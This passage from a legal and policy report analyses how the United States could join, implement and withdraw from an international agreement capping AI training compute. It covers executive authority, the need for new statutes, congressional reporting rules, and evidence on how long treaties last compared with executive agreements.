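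The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need advance approval, and smaller ones are not overseen. For further training of existing models, the ban starts at 10^23. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations. The 10^24 limit is well below the frontier, since between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025.

Scher and colleagues expect verification to need both existing and new legal authority, and they cite the statutes that Congress passed to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. The table is this report's own inference, based on the cases and statutes above, about where each commitment would fall. Lawyers could reasonably dispute several entries.

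| Commitment in the draft | President alone | Existing law might support | Needs a new statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training above 10^24 operations | Stopping federal agencies' own runs | Refusing to buy or license the export of models above the cap | Banning private runs |
| Approval of runs above 10^22 | Submitting federal runs for approval | Requiring companies to report runs | Making private runs wait for approval |
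| Monitored sites for chip clusters larger than 16 H100s | Declaring the government's own chips | Tracing chips through export records and industry surveys | Forcing owners to register or move chips |
| Inspections | Opening federal sites | Visits to companies that consent | Entry without consent |
| Limits on research | Halting the government's own projects | Grant conditions and controls on unpublished technology | Banning private research |
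| Information sharing | Sharing US intelligence | Sharing company data with consent | Compelling companies to give secrets to foreign officials |
| No AI chips for countries outside the agreement | Diplomatic pressure | Export controls, which cover most of it | Little |

Even the steps a president could generally take alone have limits. Congress may have funded a federal project on terms that bar the president from stopping it, and a binding cap on military AI could conflict with the Arms Control and Disarmament Act.

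There is a precedent for the reporting requirement. In a 2023 executive order, the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilization, to require reports on training runs above 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Oversight in MIRI's draft begins at a threshold 10,000 times lower, so a new order using that threshold would reach many more companies and universities and be easier to challenge in court.

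The approval rule would require much more than reporting. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be on site for the training, and either side could refuse permission. The developer would also have to provide all of its training code and give supervised access to its data. The Trade Secrets Act, a federal criminal statute, forbids US officials to disclose company secrets unless the law authorizes it. A sole executive agreement would be a weak defense for an official who gave such secrets to a Chinese inspector.

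Inspections also raise a constitutional problem. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors generally needed a warrant to enter a business if the owner refused them. In 1998, Congress provided for warrants for chemical weapons inspections when a company withholds consent, and it could do the same in an AI statute.

Chip owners would have 120 days to move any cluster above the size limit into a declared facility. Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership, but smaller clusters might have to move. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use, and pay compensation. Congress would still have to pass a statute authorizing the taking and appropriate money to pay for it.

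The research limits would be the hardest to impose without Congress, and perhaps even with it. Export rules generally do not cover published research, and a ban on publishing ideas about AI would face an immediate free speech challenge. Congress has restricted the publication of nuclear weapons research, but it did so through a statute written for that purpose.

The rules could also change after the United States joined. If delay posed a security risk, the head of the agreement's technical body could change the training thresholds immediately for up to 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to approve the change. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol were not enforceable law in the United States, partly because it doubted that Congress could hand lawmaking to an international body. An implementing statute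 could reduce this problem by having a US agency adopt each new threshold as a domestic rule.

### "Treaty" or "international agreement"?

AI safety researchers have argued over what to call such a document. In 2025 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, wrote that people who called for AI treaties often did not mean the kind that goes to the Senate. Shlegeris had heard that national security experts took loose use of the word as a sign of ignorance, and suggested "international agreement" as the default. But Shlegeris, who claimed no expertise, thought "treaty" was a fair name for what MIRI wanted, since major nuclear arms agreements are usually treaties.

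People familiar with MIRI's discussions said it had asked for political advice and was told that the word "agreement" would win support more easily than "treaty" but sounded easier to abandon. MIRI chose "treaty" for the draft that accompanied its leaders' book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because it wanted to state what it thought would be enough rather than what seemed politically possible. Its staff did not all agree, and the technical governance team's November draft uses "international agreement".

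One critic objected that the softer phrase implies that a sole executive agreement would be enough. If a president tried to ban AI development that way, the critic argued, companies would sue and the Supreme Court would probably side with them. *Medellín* and the tariff ruling both support that prediction. But "treaty" can also mislead, because a treaty would normally need implementing legislation too. Advocates would do better to say whether they want Congress to vote, and on what.

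### What Congress would get to see

A president who acted alone would still have to tell Congress about a binding agreement. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 originally gave the State Department 60 days after an agreement entered into force to send Congress the text. Since the 2022 amendments took effect, the department has had to report every month, include agreements that are signed but not yet in force, and describe the legal authority for each. It must also publish most of the texts. Classified agreements are exempt, but the department must still send them to Congress.

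The rules for nonbinding instruments have more gaps. The chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee can write to the Secretary of State to bring an instrument under the act, even if the State Department considers it insignificant. The senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power in April 2025 to seek the text of detention arrangements with El Salvador. But the exemption for defense and intelligence authorities still applies. The act requires officials to write down binding oral agreements, but the Congressional Research Service finds no similar explicit rule for nonbinding ones, so officials may never have to write down the Trump-Xi understanding on military AI.

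Compliance has been poor for years. Hathaway and two other law professors, Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, obtained thousands of the State Department's explanations to Congress through the Freedom of Information Act. In *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (2020), they concluded that the system did not let Congress or the public reliably judge whether agreements had legal authority. The 2022 amendments addressed some of their criticisms, but the department still often cites Article II and a statute together without saying whether either would be enough alone. In June 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, made seven recommendations, including more timely and complete reporting.

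Lawfare's publisher has sued the department for failing to publish texts on time or at all. On August 31, 2026, a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed because the act entitles the public to the information. The ruling could help outsiders obtain the text of an AI agreement, but it would not by itself let them challenge the president's power to make one.

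## How long would each kind of commitment last?

Under current practice, a president can take the United States out of an international agreement made by any route. Congress can pass a law against leaving, but nobody knows whether a court would enforce it. The routes differ more in what domestic law remains after a withdrawal. How long a commitment lasts matters for AI because Scher and colleagues expect that a halt on superintelligence might have to last decades, through many presidencies.

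The international obligation ends when the United States withdraws or the agreement expires. The domestic law ends separately, when Congress repeals it or it expires under its own terms. A government can also stop complying while both remain in force.

| Route | Who can end the international obligation | Who can end the domestic law | Who can stop complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The president, though Congress or the Senate may be able to set limits | Congress, if it passed a statute; self-executing provisions usually end with the treaty | The president, by not enforcing it; Congress, by refusing money |
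| Congressional-executive agreement | The president, though Congress may be able to set limits | Congress, unless the statute ends with the agreement | The president or Congress, in the same ways |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | The president, by revoking the orders that carry it out | The president |
| Nonbinding instrument | There is none | The president for orders, Congress for statutes | The president, at once |

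Congress can override any of these agreements inside the United States by passing a later statute. But as Hathaway notes, only the president can end the obligation to other countries, so the United States would be in breach until the president withdrew.

A statute also does little if the president will not enforce it. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. Three days later Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and he extended that order several times.

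### Are agreements backed by both houses more reliable?

Hathaway argues that an agreement approved by both houses is a more reliable commitment than a treaty, even though it needs fewer votes in the Senate. One reason is that a single statute can both approve a congressional-executive agreement and carry it out, while a treaty often needs a separate statute that Congress may never pass. The Senate consented to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste in 1992, but the United States had not ratified it when she wrote in 2008 because Congress had not passed the legislation to carry it out.

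She also argues that withdrawing from a self-executing treaty usually ends its effect in American courts, but that a president who withdraws from a congressional-executive agreement cannot repeal the statute behind it. Any duties the statute imposes independently of the agreement therefore continue until Congress changes them.

This advantage is limited. Hathaway accepts that the president may withdraw from either kind of agreement unless Congress has limited that power, so the United States could leave either one just as quickly. An AI treaty would almost certainly be backed by a statute too, and if Congress wrote the same rules for AI developers in both cases, those rules would survive withdrawal equally well. How long the commitment lasts probably depends more on how Congress drafts the statute than on which route the president chooses.

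The political scientist Lisa Martin argues instead that treaties are more reliable because they are harder to get. Winning two-thirds of the Senate takes more political effort, and a president who does not intend to keep a promise is less likely to make that effort. In her view, other governments can therefore take the choice of a treaty as a sign that the president is serious.

### What happened to 7,966 agreements

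In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko (2019) compared how long the two kinds of agreement lasted, using data on 7,966 agreements the United States made between 1982 and 2012. About 5% were treaties.

Nyarko used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients live after different treatments. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off the State Department's published list of agreements in force. Agreements still on the list at the end of the study counted as having lasted at least that long. Nyarko then estimated the risk that an agreement would end in a given year and compared treaties with executive agreements, adjusting for the subject, the partner country, the president who signed and that president's support in the Senate.

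Treaties lasted longer in every version of the model. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Nyarko put the chance of ending within the period at about 0.15 for a typical treaty and 0.5 for a typical executive agreement. These figures appear to be cumulative hazards, which add up the risk over time and are higher than the actual probabilities. The paper's survival curves imply chances of about 14% and 40%, still a large gap.

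The gap was slightly wider for agreements signed when the president had weak support in the Senate. That fits Martin's theory, since such a president has a harder time getting a treaty approved, but Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary. Every president in the period needed votes from the other party to get a treaty approved, so approval was always hard to win.

The State Department's list does not separate sole executive agreements from those authorized by Congress. If sole agreements were unusually short-lived, they alone could explain why executive agreements end sooner than treaties. Nyarko tested this by assuming that the shortest-lived 10% of executive agreements were all sole agreements and removing them. Treaties still lasted longer. This is a demanding test because some sole agreements last for decades, and in older counts they made up only 5% to 6% of all agreements. But those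 counts stop in 1972, and the share may have changed since then.

The study's bigger limitation as a test of Hathaway's argument is that Congress had authorized most of the executive agreements in the data in advance, while she defends only agreements that Congress approves after seeing the text. For the published article, Nyarko used Hathaway's list of statutes to look for agreements that Congress had approved afterward, but that list is short and this part of the analysis covers only 1982 to 2000. The results are therefore much better evidence about routine agreements than about the kind Hathaway recommends.

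### Were the shorter agreements meant to be short?

In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos makes the most damaging criticism of the study, which is that it does not account for how long governments meant each agreement to last. The study counts an agreement that expires on schedule after three years as a failure, even though it served its purpose.

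She gives the example of agreements to sell surplus American crops abroad. The United States and Taiwan kept cooperating through four short agreements between 1957 and 1967, changing the products and quantities each time as markets changed. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 also had a fixed term, which helped countries sign it despite disagreeing about export quotas. They renegotiated the quotas in later agreements, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in 1962 to 30.8% in 1983.

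Koremenos also examined how long agreements were meant to last, using a random sample of 234 international agreements, 76 of which the United States joined. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed end date. They were also more likely to cover subjects where governments could not predict how the benefits and drawbacks would change. The sample is small, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

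The State Department's list has other weaknesses as a measure of reliability. Swaine (2019) notes in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* that the list does not record why an agreement ended. The other country may have withdrawn, or the two governments may have replaced the agreement with a better one. An agreement that everyone ignores can also stay on the list for years. And a treaty may last because it requires little. Koremenos suggests that the United States accepted some permanent human rights treaties partly because they were vague.

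Despite these criticisms, the study still shows that treaties stayed in force longer than executive agreements on similar subjects with the same countries. It does not show that the Senate's vote made them last longer. Presidents may choose treaties for arrangements that both sides already expect to be permanent. Sending a three-year AI agreement to the Senate would not extend its term.

There is also little evidence that foreign governments insist on a Senate vote as proof of good faith. Supporters of that idea cite the SALT II arms agreement of 1979 and the 2002 agreement with Russia on nuclear warheads, but Swaine found that American senators, not Moscow, demanded the treaty form in both cases. Moscow did want the 2002 agreement to be binding, but a congressional-executive agreement would have been binding too.

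### Who can take the United States out?

The Constitution does not say who can end a treaty. In the 19th century, presidents often asked Congress or the Senate to approve a withdrawal, but withdrawing alone became common in the 20th. International law makes this easy because the Vienna Convention allows a country to leave on the terms the agreement sets, and a notice signed by its president or foreign minister is enough.

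The Supreme Court left the question open in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). President Carter had ended a defense treaty with Taiwan without a vote in Congress, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members sued. The Court ordered the case dismissed, but no majority agreed on the reason. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question. In 2002 a district judge dismissed a similar suit by 32 members of the House over President George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

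Most legal scholars now accept that a president can withdraw from an agreement without Congress's approval. According to Section 313 of the Fourth Restatement, a president may do so if international law permits it and Congress has not already set limits (Nevitt and Patel, 2026, *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*). Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, disagrees and argues that leaving an agreement should take about as much approval from Congress as joining it did. His rule would make an AI agreement much harder to leave, but no court has adopted it.

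The law on congressional-executive agreements is even less settled. In 2018 the Justice Department concluded that President Trump could withdraw from NAFTA on his own, because the agreement had an exit clause and Congress had approved it without restricting the clause's use. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department did not address what would happen if Congress had expressly forbidden withdrawal. The law professor Curtis Bradley argues that presidents can leave these agreements as easily as they can leave treaties. He does not think Congress's power over foreign commerce makes trade agreements different, because presidents used to end trade treaties on their own. Others reply that leaving a trade agreement can change the rules of commerce as much as joining one.

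The Justice Department went further in 2020, when the Trump administration began to leave the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. Congress had passed a law requiring four months' notice before the United States began to leave, but the administration did not wait. The department argued that the notice rule interfered with the president's "exclusive authority to execute treaties and to conduct diplomacy". By that reasoning, Congress could not delay an exit from an AI treaty by even a few months.

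Congress took the opposite position on NATO. A December 2023 statute forbids the president to leave the North Atlantic Treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. A president who defied it would be acting where presidential power is weakest under *Youngstown*. But someone would still have to get a court to hear the case. Brookings' *Congress’s Control Over Treaty Exit*, a summary of a 2024 seminar for congressional staff, notes that judges have consistently turned away suits by individual members of Congress. A suit authorized by a whole chamber, or brought by a company that the withdrawal had directly harmed, would have a better chance. The Supreme Court has also narrowed the political question doctrine since *Goldwater*, which may help when a president's action conflicts with a statute.

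### Iran, Paris and the climate convention

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 shows how quickly a nonbinding commitment can end. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, and the United States and other powers lifted sanctions. President Obama did not seek congressional approval. Congress never repealed the American sanctions laws, and Obama suspended many of the sanctions with waivers that had to be renewed. In May 2018, less than three years after the deal, President Trump announced that the United States was leaving and brought the sanctions back. He did not need an exit clause or a new law, because the deal was nonbinding and the sanctions laws were still in force.

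The Paris Agreement is binding, but the United States has now left it twice. President Obama joined in 2016. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but under the agreement's terms, countries could not give notice of withdrawal for the first three years and then had to wait another year to leave. The exit took effect on November 4, 2020, the day after Trump lost the presidential election. President Biden rejoined within weeks of taking office, and Trump began the second withdrawal on his first day back in 2025. The waiting periods kept the United States in the agreement for most of Trump's first term but did not make his administration pursue its goals.

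The Senate's unanimous consent in 1992 did not protect the UN climate convention either. On January 7, 2026, Trump announced that the United States would leave it, along with more than 60 other agreements and organizations. The convention requires a year's notice, so the withdrawal could not take effect before January 2027. Nevitt and Patel expect the withdrawal to stand, because Congress has passed no law against it and courts are unlikely to intervene.

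A later president could probably reverse the decision without a new vote. The law professor Jean Galbraith has argued that the president could ask the Senate again, rejoin through an executive agreement, or rely on the Senate's original consent. Nevitt and Patel favor the last option because the 1992 resolution did not limit its approval to a single period of membership. They calculate that a president who took office in 2029 could rejoin both the convention and the Paris Agreement within 120 days. Congress could prevent this by cancelling the 1992 resolution.

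The United States joined the International Labour Organization in 1934 under a joint resolution of Congress, left in 1977 and returned in 1980 without a new vote. This precedent supports Galbraith's argument about treaties only by analogy, because the United States had joined through a congressional-executive agreement.

Being able to rejoin easily would help less with an AI agreement than with a climate agreement. A country that rejoins the Paris Agreement can start cutting emissions again. If American companies trained much more powerful models while the United States was out of an AI agreement for two years, rejoining would not undo what the companies had learned, and other countries could not be sure that every copy of the models had been deleted.

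### Making an AI agreement harder to leave

A notice period is the simplest protection against sudden withdrawal. The trade agreement with Mexico and Canada requires six months, and the climate agreements require a year. Negotiators could also copy the Paris Agreement's rule that forbids giving notice in the first few years. The obligations and inspections should continue until the notice period ends, because a developer could finish a large training run in far less than a year. The risk of a long notice period is that other countries would know the limits were about to end and have time to prepare to race.

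Congress could also restrict withdrawal in the statute that approves the agreement. Hathaway thinks it can require a new statute before the president may leave. It probably cannot rely on a vote of both houses that never goes to the president, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that legislative action must be presented to the president. For a treaty, the Senate could attach a similar condition to its consent. Brookings also suggests authorizing the House or Senate to sue, and notifying whoever keeps the agreement's records so that other governments know about the limits. A president could still follow the 2020 opinion and ignore these limits, but partners would have grounds to question the withdrawal notice.

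A separate domestic law offers firmer protection. If Congress imposed a training cap directly on developers, without tying it to membership in the agreement, the cap would remain after a withdrawal. Repealing it would take both houses and the president, or two-thirds of each house over a veto. But the other countries would no longer have any obligations to the United States under the agreement, and American companies would have a strong argument for repeal. The president could also refuse to enforce the cap, as happened with the TikTok ban, unless Congress gave someone else the power to sue to enforce it.

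Koremenos's evidence suggests that giving an agreement an end date can help it last when conditions are hard to predict, as they are with AI. Scher and colleagues note that models trained with the same amount of computing become more capable as methods improve, so a limit that is sensible today may be far too loose in five years. The United States, Mexico and Canada hold regular joint reviews of their trade agreement, at which they can extend its term. An AI agreement could do the same for its technical limits while keeping its inspections and its ban on superintelligence permanent. Putting an end date on the whole agreement would be riskier, because it could expire without a successor, as New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, did in February 2026.

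Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, members would also deny AI chips to countries that did not join, could impose sanctions on them, and would disrupt their work on superintelligence if necessary. A country that left would presumably face the same penalties. That could keep most members from leaving, but it would work less well on the United States or China, because the other members would depend on those two countries to enforce the penalties.
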